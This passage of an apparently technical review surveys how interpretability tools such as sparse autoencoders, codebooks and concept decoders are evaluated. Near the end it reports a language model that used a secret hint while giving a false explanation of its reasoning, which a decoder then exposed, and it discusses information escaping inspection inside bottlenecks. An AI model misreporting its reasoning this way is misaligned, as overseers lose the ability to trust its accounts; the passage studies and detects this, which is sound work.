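A test with equal numbers of firing and silent passages avoids this problem but can make an overly broad label look accurate. Suppose the code fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge makes errors at the same rates as in the table. In 10,000 passages, it finds 8 of the 10 that activate the code but also raises 999 false alarms. The F1 is 0.016, compared with 0.84 on the balanced test, so only the sample with realistic frequencies shows that the label is much too broad. Many codes fire rarely, so this matters for codebooks too.

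Two variants change the judge's task. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the unit. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the unit activates on each token, which is more informative but takes more compute. A low score on any of these tests can also mean that the model that wrote the description missed a simple pattern, as it did with "Stark".

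Scoring the same SAE again gives a slightly different result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE five times and got an average AutoInterp score of 0.839, with enough variation that a difference of less than 0.016 between two single scores is unreliable. Variation between training runs is a bigger problem. When Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each, only seven of 34 metrics clearly distinguished the variants, and AutoInterp was not one of them.

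### Sparse probing and feature absorption

Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a unit. The researcher takes texts labelled for a property such as sentiment or profession, finds the unit whose average activation differs most between texts with and without that property, and trains a simple classifier on that unit alone. High accuracy means the unit tracks the concept. The classifier can also use the best two or five units together. The researcher fixes the concepts in advance, which avoids the bias in Tamkin and colleagues' comparison with neurons, where the features were chosen by looking at the codes.

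Probing covers only concepts for which someone has labelled data, and most units are never examined. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of units, some will also match a concept by chance. Chanin tested the method on artificial data with known features, and SAEs that recovered the features better tended to score higher. But with 16 units per probe, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, even though the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A version with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable metric in the audit.

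The other tests can easily miss a failure called feature absorption. Suppose one unit stands for mammals and another for pigs. A text about a pig should activate both, but if the pig unit's output vector also includes the "mammal" direction, the SAE can represent the text with the pig unit alone. Training for sparsity favors using fewer active units, so the mammal unit comes to mean "mammals except pigs". Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a unit for words starting with S that fires on 95% of them but not on an arbitrary 5%.

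AutoInterp would rarely detect those gaps, because few of the passages it randomly selects from those where a unit is silent would contain the missing words. The absorption test therefore uses the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. It finds the main units for a letter, then looks for words starting with that letter where these units stay silent and another unit makes up for them. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. A codebook with a small k creates a similar incentive, because combining two concepts in one code frees a place for something else. The absorption test provides little evidence about absorption among concepts other than spelling.

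### Interventions

In RAVEL, one of the SAEBench evaluations, the researcher encodes the token "Paris" with the SAE and replaces some of its unit values with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The choice of units to copy is itself trained to produce this result. A good score therefore shows that some set of units can flip the answer, but not that each unit in the set has a meaning. Changing a few important units can also be enough when many others carry the same concept. Karvonen and colleagues added two tests that set units to zero to see whether a concept disappears completely:

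- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, such as profession and gender. The researcher zeroes the units for gender and measures how much better the classifier identifies professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation zeroes the units for one class, such as one profession, and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

Both tests did badly in the audit. With 500 units removed, their scores fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features of the artificial data, and spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. RAVEL gave stable scores, but it needs a real language model, so Chanin could not check it against known features.

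### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds the features a model uses, a second SAE with different random starting weights should find them again. Researchers usually check this by comparing the units' output vectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that only 30% of features recurred in SAEs with 131,000 units trained on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B.

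Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in seven of ten models, the most important features were less likely than randomly chosen ones to recur in another SAE. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's loss rose when they removed it, and counted it as recurring if the other SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

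The cause was a few extremely large activations, which put most of the variation in the data along a single direction. An SAE can build this direction from many combinations of features, and each training run learned a different one. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, though, the share stayed between 44% and 68%.

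Finding the same feature in two runs is useful evidence that it is not an accident of one run, but researchers may still be unable to explain it.

### Random transformers

A good measure of understanding should give a much lower score when the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model and on versions with random weights. One version replaced every weight matrix with noise that had the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else, and a third used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

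They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of the features and tested them by fuzzing. Results for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer for the smallest model.

The likely reason is that a random network still gives each token its own recognisable pattern. An SAE can turn that pattern into a feature for "trainers" or "papers", which is easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while in random models it was usually lower and did not increase. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

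Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* blamed the scoring method rather than SAEs. One pointed out that the sampled features from random models were all single-token features. Another quoted a similar control from Anthropic's first SAE paper in 2023, in which a one-layer transformer with random weights gave many single-token features, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

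These replies are compatible with the paper's claim, which is only that a high average score is not enough to show learned computation. They also suggest that researchers would do better to report the scores of multi-token features next to those from an untrained model.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In the frozen-decoder version, each unit's output vector stays at its random starting value. In the frozen-encoder version, the directions that activate the units stay random, and training changes only the thresholds and output vectors. The soft-frozen decoder lets the output vectors change as long as their cosine similarity with their starting values stays at least 0.8.

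The table shows results for SAEs with 73,728 units, about 160 of them active at a time, on the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one unit | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
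| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On AutoInterp, the soft-frozen SAE scored about 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each metric, and no single baseline matches it on all of them. With three runs per condition, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

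The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves the unit a lot of room to learn. The two fully frozen baselines are cleaner tests, and they do clearly worse on RAVEL. But the frozen decoder comes within 0.03 of the trained SAE on sparse probing, so a good score there is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own directions.

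One objection is that SAE units might be meaningful in groups rather than individually. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer single units. They add that the best baselines were only 3% to 8% behind when a probe could use five units.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check a code directly only by building data or a model whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors with 100 entries from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active units. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well and still miss most rare features.

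*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests whether a transformer's activations can be described as a small set of states. The data come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between four hidden states and emits one of six symbols at each step. The transformer receives only the symbols. In the easy version, the first state emits its most common symbol 78% of the time, so the symbols largely reveal the state. That share falls to 45% in the medium version and 24% in the hard one, while the probabilities of moving between states stay the same.

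X trained five small transformers on each version, and all came within about 0.02 nats per token of the best possible loss. The method then sorts each model's activation vectors into four clusters with k-means, treats the clusters as states, and estimates transition probabilities by counting how often each state follows another. The table gives the KL divergence between the estimated and true probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match. For the last column, X replaced an activation vector with one from another sequence and measured how much more the output changed when the new vector came from a different cluster than when it came from the same one.

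| Version | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled states | Extra effect of a different cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.227 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.072 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.002 |

The match is good in the easy version, but an untrained transformer gives almost the same transition table because the visible symbols already reveal most of the states. Training clearly improves the match only in the medium version. In the hard version, the four clusters are no better than random states, although the model's predictions are still close to the best possible.

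This failure makes sense, because the best predictor of such data keeps a probability for each of the four states rather than settling on one. These probabilities change continuously as symbols arrive, and when the evidence is weak, they need not form four separate clusters. Trying to force the model into a chosen state gave similar results. In the easy version, inserting the average vector of the right cluster reduced the distance from that state's true output from 0.785 to 0.323, while the wrong cluster raised it to 0.938. In the hard version, the right and wrong clusters gave almost the same distance, 0.0223 and 0.0228. Running the activations through an SAE first did not help in any version.

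The transformers had only two layers, and the method received the correct number of states and used true labels to match them to clusters. Real language comes with neither a known number of states nor true labels. The test is still a useful warning about codebooks, because anyone can draw a state diagram from a finite list of codes, even when the network is tracking something continuous. Tamkin and colleagues' finite-state machine is closer to the easy case, since two visible digits identify each state completely.

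### Applying the measures to native codes

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "feature": a direction that an SAE finds, a component that the model's later computation depends on, and a property of the data that a person would recognise. A native code is a feature in the second sense by construction. Whether it also matches a property that a person would recognise has to be tested empirically, because the model's use of the code is not evidence either way.

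Some of the tests mean something different when the bottleneck is trained as part of the network. A random feature direction in an SAE suggests that the SAE has not found what the model uses. It doesn't suggest this in Mack and colleagues' model, because they compute most of the feature directions from a fixed formula and the rest of the network learns to work with them. Agreement between runs also has a different meaning. Two SAEs fitted to the same model are competing descriptions of it, whereas two codebook models trained from different starting weights are different networks that each use their own codes. If those codes don't match, neither set is wrong, but someone has to label the second model's codes from scratch.

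Random transformers remain a problem because a codebook placed in an untrained network could also have codes that fire on single tokens. Any AutoInterp score therefore needs to be compared with the score of an untrained codebook model.

AutoInterp and sparse probing also rely only on the inputs that activate a code. The code for "the next digit is 5" in the finite-state example might therefore get a confused description and a poor score. A researcher would discover its meaning only by inserting the code into other contexts and checking whether the model predicts a 5.

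## Do discrete codes correspond to concepts a person would recognise?

The most direct evidence against discrete codes matching recognisable concepts comes from Eaton and colleagues. They tested whether the codes of a game-playing agent stood for things in the game, such as water or grass, and found that only a handful did.

The agent, IRIS, learns a model of its environment as well as a way of acting in it. The environment was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. A vector-quantized autoencoder represents each frame of the game as a set of codes from a codebook of 512, and a transformer learns to predict what comes next.

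Eaton and colleagues fully trained the agent, then recorded 127,434 steps from 714 games. Each time the agent used a code, they drew a heatmap with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a chosen part of a network. They discarded the 90% of heatmaps that were completely empty, which left 205,231 heatmaps for 477 codes.

They then cut out the highlighted regions and ran these crops through ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on photographs, to measure how similar the crops for each code were. For most codes, the crops were hardly more alike than random ones. The exceptions included codes that usually highlighted stone, grass, water or the numbers in the player's inventory, but some of these also had crops that didn't fit. Among the ten most consistent of the common codes, only a few had crops that formed a tight cluster, and some had several clusters.

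Some pairs of codes were more consistent. When codes 344 and 424 appeared in the same frame, each highlighted nearly the same thing every time. However, all of those frames came from a single game, in which neighbouring frames look alike anyway. The two most common pairs each appeared in only about 0.1% of frames, so reading codes in pairs would not explain much of what the agent sees.

Eaton and colleagues suggest a reason for the poor match. The codes are trained only to reconstruct the whole frame together, and the encoder is so deep that every vector it produces depends on the whole frame. The network can therefore spread a tree over several codes, or mix it with its surroundings, without making the reconstruction worse.

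One counterexample is enough to support Eaton and colleagues' main conclusion that vector quantization alone does not guarantee readable codes. Their study is weaker evidence about codebooks in general, since it covers one agent in one game and its measurements are indirect. Standard Grad-CAM discards negative influences, so a code with an empty heatmap may still have depended on the frame, yet the analysis leaves out the nine in ten cases where the heatmap was empty. A network trained on photographs may also assess small pieces of pixel art poorly. Crops would not reveal a code whose meaning lies in its effect, like the code for "the next digit is 5" in the finite-state transformer. Eaton and colleagues did not swap codes to see how the rebuilt or predicted frame changed.

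### Why the data do not single out human concepts

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this problem. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and an encoder has two on-off units. It could use one unit for colour and the other for shape, or one for colour and the other for "red square or blue circle".

| Picture | Colour unit, shape unit | Colour unit, mixed unit |
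|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Red circle | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Blue square | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Blue circle | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In both versions, the two units together identify the picture exactly, so a decoder can rebuild it perfectly. The units are also statistically independent in both, meaning that knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the other. Therefore, neither reconstruction error nor a test for independence can be used to identify the version a person would choose.

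Researchers aim for disentanglement, which means representing each underlying factor of the data, such as colour or shape, separately. Hsu and colleagues explain that many sets of independent variables can fit the same data, so nobody can reliably recover the true ones from the data alone. Baykal and colleagues cite Locatello and colleagues (2019) for the general result that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions.

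Given this result, a network can still learn a readable representation, but something other than the data has to favour it, such as the architecture, the training method or labels. A codebook adds the assumption that a finite list of states is enough, but it doesn't determine which states those should be.

### Latent quantization

Hsu and colleagues add two assumptions meant to favour readable representations. Their method, latent quantization, gives each entry of the encoder's output its own small codebook of single numbers and rounds the entry to the closest number in it. With 12 entries and 10 values each, the decoder can receive 10¹² different combinations, although the layer stores only 120 numbers.

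Each value therefore appears in a huge number of combinations, and decoding is easier if the value means the same thing in all of them. When training moves one value, it moves every combination that contains it. In an ordinary codebook, moving one code affects only the inputs assigned to that code, so nothing encourages different codes to share a consistent structure.

The other assumption is that the true decoder is simple. Strong weight decay shrinks all the network's weights during training, so weights stay large only where this clearly reduces the error. In the example above, a decoder that receives colour and shape can use each unit directly, while one that receives the mixed unit must first combine both units to work out the shape. This takes extra computation, so weight decay should favour the first decoder. Hsu and colleagues present this link between simplicity and truth as a conjecture.

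The layer is trained with the straight-through estimator and the same two quantization losses as a VQ-VAE, but those losses have much less weight. Single numbers are less likely than long vectors to drift away from their codes, and the lower weight lets the network rearrange its values more freely during training.

Their main score, modularity, measures whether each entry carries information about only one factor. For each entry, they calculate what share of the uncertainty about each factor it removes, then divide the largest share by the sum of the shares. They average this ratio over all entries. For example, if there are two factors and an entry removes 60% of the uncertainty about colour and 20% of the uncertainty about shape, its ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. They then rescale the ratio so that 0 means an even spread over the factors and 1 means a single factor, which turns 0.75 into 0.5.

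The test data are images whose factors of variation are known. Shapes3D, the simplest set, varies the colour of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and shape, and the camera angle. MPI3D contains photographs of a real robot arm. The β-VAE in the table is a continuous autoencoder with an adjustable penalty meant to encourage disentanglement.

| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
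|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Latent quantization | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Latent quantization, no weight decay | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Latent quantization, one shared codebook | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Without weight decay, latent quantization is only slightly better than the β-VAE, so most of its advantage depends on combining quantization with weight decay. Weight decay also helps an ordinary VQ-VAE, which then scores 0.74 on Falcor3D, a little above latent quantization.

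Hsu and colleagues also changed one entry at a time and decoded the result. Each change usually altered one property of the picture, and sometimes two. This is closer to what a person would want from a readable code than anything in the Crafter study.

One factor can be spread across several entries even when the modularity score is high. Hsu and colleagues gave each network twice as many entries as factors, and some factors had up to 40 values, too many for a single entry with 10 values to represent. A reader may have to look at two or three entries together to find out where the robot arm is.

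The benchmarks also suit the method unusually well. Their factors are discrete and almost free of noise, like the model's own units, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their assumptions to the benchmarks. They tuned a setting for each method and dataset and kept the best configuration. They probably judged this by the disentanglement scores, in which case the tuning relied on the true factors, which are unknown for ordinary data. They also say they do not understand why the method works as well as it does.

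### Factor-quantized autoencoders

Baykal and colleagues object to giving every entry a codebook of the same size. Shapes3D has four object shapes but 15 camera angles, so any single size is too large for shape or too small for camera angle. Their FactorQVAE uses one list of 64 numbers for all entries, and the network learns which entries use which numbers. It samples the numbers with Gumbel-softmax.

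They also penalise total correlation, which measures how far the entries are from being independent. To estimate it, they take the codes for a batch of images and shuffle each entry separately across the batch, so the first entry of a code might come from one image and the second from another. Shuffling destroys any relationship between the entries, so if a second network can distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, the real entries must be dependent. The autoencoder learns to make the two indistinguishable.

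The table gives modularity again, with the original results for latent quantization alongside those that Baykal and colleagues got when they trained it themselves.

| Method | Shapes3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent quantization, original results | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Latent quantization, trained by Baykal and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Shared codebook, no penalty | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
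| Shared codebook with penalty (FactorQVAE) | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

The penalty helps on the two easier datasets. It is not enough on its own, because the colour unit and the mixed unit in the earlier example are already independent, so it would not penalise them. On MPI3D, the penalty makes little difference, and a continuous method with the same penalty scores higher, at 0.40. Baykal and colleagues conclude that no method they tested reaches an acceptable level on this dataset. They suspect that the factors in real environments depend on one another and are a mix of discrete and continuous.

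The drop in latent quantization's scores matters as much as the improvement from the penalty. Baykal and colleagues used the same network architecture for every method and consider such differences from published results too small to affect their conclusions. But they mention no weight decay in their settings for latent quantization, and Hsu and colleagues' own version without weight decay scored 0.69 on Shapes3D, close to the new 0.71. The method therefore seems to depend heavily on details unrelated to the discrete codes. Rankings also change with the measure. Latent quantization still beats FactorQVAE on an older disentanglement score for Shapes3D, by 0.91 to 0.86.

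Baykal and colleagues also tested replacing the single numbers in their shared list with short vectors. With 8 numbers per code, modularity on Shapes3D fell from 0.84 to 0.59, and with 16 it fell to 0.51, while reconstruction improved slightly. They had predicted this, reasoning that longer codes can carry more information, which lets training improve reconstruction while separating the factors less well. The codes in a language model's codebook are much longer, with hundreds or thousands of numbers each.

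In FactorQVAE, swapping one entry between two images usually swapped one property, such as wall colour. In one pair of images, though, swapping an entry for floor colour did not transfer the exact colour, so the entry's effect depended on the rest of the image.

### Codes fitted to finished language models

These autoencoders learn their codes while they learn to represent the data. Researchers have also fitted codebooks to already-trained networks to see whether the codes correspond to concepts the network learned on its own.

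*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* fits 400 codes to the mapping from one layer of a language model to a later one, such as from layer 8 to layer 12 of RoBERTa, a text classifier. An encoder slightly adjusts each word's activation vector, a quantizer replaces it with a nearby code, and a small transformer predicts the later layer's activations from the sequence of codes. The small transformer also receives the unquantized vectors, so the codes do not have to carry all the information. Removing this extra input made the codes more alike in eight of nine settings.

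Some codes clearly separate different uses of the same word. In film reviews, "entertainment" went to one code in a negative review and to another in a positive one. 91% of the words assigned to the first code came from negative reviews, and 97% of those assigned to the second came from positive ones. But the separation is much weaker on average. Across the tasks with two labels, 60% to 76% of a code's words came from its more common label, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

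In RoBERTa, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the labels, sentences with the same label shared 2.1 to 7.6 times as many codes. The ratio was between 1.05 and 1.55 for BERT, Qwen and Llama.

To test whether the codes mattered, the researchers found the most influential word in each text, looked up its code, and removed that code's direction from the vector representing the whole text. They checked whether a separate classifier could still predict the label from the altered vector. Their method caused the largest drop in accuracy in five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, ordinary clustering in three, a codebook fitted to a single layer in two, and two types of sparse autoencoder in one each.

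The paper's headline figure, a drop in accuracy of up to 93%, comes from RoBERTa on film reviews, where removing the selected code's direction cut accuracy from 87.8% to 5.9%. With only two labels, a classifier that has lost all the relevant information should still be right about half the time. An accuracy of 5.9% means that the edit reversed nearly every answer, so the classifier still had information about the label but used it to predict the opposite label. Removing a random direction left accuracy at 81.9%, and removing the direction of another code in use left it at 62.0%, so the selected code did matter more than others. With the single-layer codebook, accuracy fell almost as far, to 6.3%, so the result gives little support to the cross-layer design.

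The comparison with SAEs may also be unfair. A code is a position in activation space, so it includes whatever all the activation vectors have in common. The average cosine similarity between codes was 0.75 in this case and 0.91 for RoBERTa on news articles. Removing one code's direction therefore removes a large part of what the vectors share, whereas an SAE direction usually represents something more specific. The test also edits only the vector given to a separate classifier and leaves the language model's own run unchanged, so it does not show that the model uses the codes.

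The most relevant evidence comes from a small study in which 14 participants looked at word clouds of words that shared a code with the key word in a film review. Without seeing the review, they guessed whether the model had classified it as positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% for word clouds made by clustering, and agreed with one another much more often. The study used only 19 reviews and did not include SAEs.

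Four language models also rated how well each method's concepts explained the predictions, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The codes averaged 1.89, the cross-layer SAE 1.80 and clustering 1.68. People can therefore recognise something in these codes, but the study with participants tested only the distinction between positive and negative, which RoBERTa had been trained to make.

### Symbols from a video model

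Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, looked for discrete symbols in V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video. The model has no decoder to turn these representations back into pictures, so a short list of symbols could help people inspect them.

Liu ran the unchanged model on 48 videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching. The model turns 16 frames of video into 1,568 vectors, each covering a small patch of the picture over two frames. A trained linear layer shortened each vector, and a quantizer assigned it to one of eight codes, five of which remained in use. Liu took the most common code in each video as its symbol.

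The same code was the most common in all five activities. It made up almost all of the codes for archery, about 90% for bowling and about 70% for marching. Liu reports statistically significant differences between the activities and interprets the shared code as a sign that the model has learned physical structure common to all five, such as gravity and the movement of the human body.

The evidence supports little more than a weak statistical difference. The symbols carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about which of two activities a video showed, whereas telling the activities apart perfectly would take 1 bit. Liu acknowledges that the significance tests treat patches from the same video as independent, although there were only nine or ten videos per activity. With so few videos, the 10% of bowling videos with a different symbol would be about one video.

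A dominant code could also be a product of the method. Liu argues that any structure in the symbols must come from the video model, because its weights never change, but the linear layer between the model and the codebook does change. The only loss Liu describes for this layer rewards it for placing vectors close to a code, not for keeping different vectors apart, so the layer can achieve a low loss by sending nearly all vectors to the same place. Liu recognises that eight codes may be too few and that quantization can impose boundaries on smooth data, and plans to try larger codebooks.

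### Training codes to match labelled concepts

The most direct way to give units recognisable meanings is to specify those meanings in advance, as in the concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A bird classifier of this kind might first predict labelled properties such as wing colour and beak shape, then choose the species from those predictions alone. A person can read the predicted properties to see why the model chose a species, or correct a wrong property and see whether the answer changes.

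The identifiability problem no longer applies to the labelled concepts, because the labels specify which representation is wanted. However, someone has to choose the concepts and label the training data, and the model cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought of. If the list leaves out a property that distinguishes two species, the model must either confuse them or encode the missing information in units labelled for other concepts. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) notes that later versions have relaxed the need for hand-picked concepts and labels.

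Hsu and colleagues also mention forms of supervision that take less work, such as labelling only a few examples or showing the network pairs of examples that differ in just one or a few factors. In the example with coloured shapes, a red square could be paired with a blue square, so that only colour differs. Between these two pictures, the colour-and-shape version changes one unit and the mixed version changes both, so a preference for changing few units would now favour the readable version.

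### Training concepts to be useful to a second model

Huang and colleagues train a sparse list of concepts, without labelling them, so that one language model can use the list to answer questions about another. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, their method is for studying an existing model, which it leaves unchanged.

An encoder reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 15 and, for each token, keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts. The list includes each concept's strength, so it is sparse but not discrete. A decoder, a copy of the same language model with a small set of trainable weights added, receives only this list and a question. The encoder never sees the question, so its description has to be general rather than tailored to a particular answer.

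Training starts with ordinary web text, split into 48-token passages. The original model reads the first 32 tokens, and the encoder describes the model's activations on the last 16 of these. The decoder then predicts the remaining 16 tokens from that description. Next, Huang and colleagues freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as the user's job or marital status.

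Dead concepts were a problem here as well. Nearly a third of the concepts stopped being selected during a run of 72 million tokens. More than 90% of the concepts stayed active when training included an additional loss that pushes unused concepts towards activation vectors they nearly match.

This training did not make the concepts clearly easier to read than SAE features. Below 36 million training tokens, the concepts had higher AutoInterp scores than SAE features trained on the same text. With more data, the concepts' scores levelled off, and SAEs with 50 active features overtook them. Scores also levelled off for SAE variants trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. The training goal therefore seems to cause the levelling off, since a concept can be good enough for predicting text without being easy to describe.

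The decoder could still do things that the original model could not do when asked directly. In one test, users disguised a request for dangerous instructions as part of a dream. When asked what the model was thinking about, the decoder identified the harmful action about half the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. In another test, the original model used a secret hint to answer a question about prime numbers, but its explanation described a clever trick instead, and the decoder often revealed the hint.

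But the list of 16 concepts left out useful information. For one of the three types of disguised request, giving the decoder the full activations instead of the concepts more than tripled its success rate. The full activations also gave the best results on the secret hints. Performance with the 16 concepts improved with more training, which suggests that some of the information was lost because the encoder had not been trained for long enough.

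The main advantage of the list is that a person can check which concepts the decoder had when it gave an answer. In one example, the model assumed that its user was male, and the active concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A reader can see the connection, although neither description mentions gender.

Other checks are less convincing. When the original model refused a harmful request, it usually cited the user's safety, while the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues found support for the decoder's explanation in the list of active concepts, where a concept described as covering legal or formal contexts was strongly active for 48 of 50 such requests. However, that description also includes full stops and references to future events. It is hard to tell whether legal considerations influenced the refusals without knowing how often the concept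 is active on harmless requests.

The evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. The original model often says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of them. An earlier study had suppressed neurons related to dates, and the model then gave the right answer. That intervention supports the view that date-related concepts cause the mistake. It is much stronger evidence than the agreement between the decoder and the list of active concepts, since both come from the same activations.

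## Can information hide inside a bottleneck or pass around it?

People inspecting a bottleneck usually look at a short list of the units that fired or the codes the layer selected, but later layers may receive information that the list leaves out. An early attempt to design a more readable language model had this problem in 2022.

### Faint activations

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of MLP neurons so that strong neurons suppress weak ones. If x is the vector of inputs to the neurons, the function is

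SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Each entry is multiplied by a positive weight from softmax, which gives most of the weight to the largest entries. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) stays roughly the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The multiplication therefore weakens features spread over many neurons but keeps a feature strong if it has its own neuron.

With this change alone, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard spread, removed this loss in performance in models of up to 50 billion parameters.

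To measure readability, some of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated each of 60 neurons per model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, then judged whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model.

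The LayerNorm also lets faint activations affect later layers. SoLU turns (4, 0, 4, 0) into about (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) into about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0). The LayerNorm then turns both into (1, −1, 1, −1), so later layers receive the same input in both cases. A person reading the neurons before the LayerNorm would probably ignore the fainter pattern.

One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted the apparent role of a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, though the check was informal and not blinded. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU makes some features more readable and probably hides others. They took the recovery in performance after they added the LayerNorm as circumstantial evidence for superposition. However, they had originally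 added it to help with scaling and optimisation, which could explain part of the recovery. They later lost confidence in their readability measure, because a neuron that is consistent when it fires strongly can still respond to unrelated things when it fires weakly.

### Graded strengths

The strength of a neuron's activation can also carry information that its label leaves out. Suppose a neuron labelled "month" fires at 2 for the month of April and at 3 for a person called April. A later neuron that computes ReLU(x − 2.5), where x is the first neuron's activation, fires only for the person. Someone who checks only whether the "month" neuron fired will miss this distinction.

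The binary sparse autoencoders and transcoders of Quirke and colleagues set every active unit to exactly 1, which removes both faint and graded activations. One of their ordinary transcoder features shows why this might help. It fired on documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, but on many kinds of text at lower strengths.

One study compared binary and continuous transcoders on two language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. Llama 3.1 described 100 features from each of four layers, and the study scored the descriptions with F1 on balanced tests. For the smaller model, the binary transcoders matched or beat the continuous ones on fuzzing at every layer and every k from 16 to 128. But replacing the language model's MLP block with a binary transcoder raised its loss more than replacing it with a continuous one.

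The binary transcoders also had more features that fired very often. In layer 9 of the smaller model, one binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than a tenth. These frequent features tended to have low scores. A plain average gives them little weight because it counts every feature equally, but a reader sees them constantly. For example, if one feature fires on 1% of tokens and scores 0.9, and another fires on 50% and scores 0.3, the plain average is 0.6 but the average weighted by frequency is 0.31. When scores were weighted by frequency, the continuous transcoders did slightly better than the binary ones on the smaller model, reversing the result from the plain average.

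Results differed on the larger model, where binary transcoders led on both plain fuzzing scores (0.88 to 0.78) and weighted ones (0.80 to 0.66). Their weighted lead was smaller (0.70 to 0.67) on the detection test, in which the judge only decides whether a passage activates the feature. These figures come from a single training run, while the smaller model had three runs per setting.

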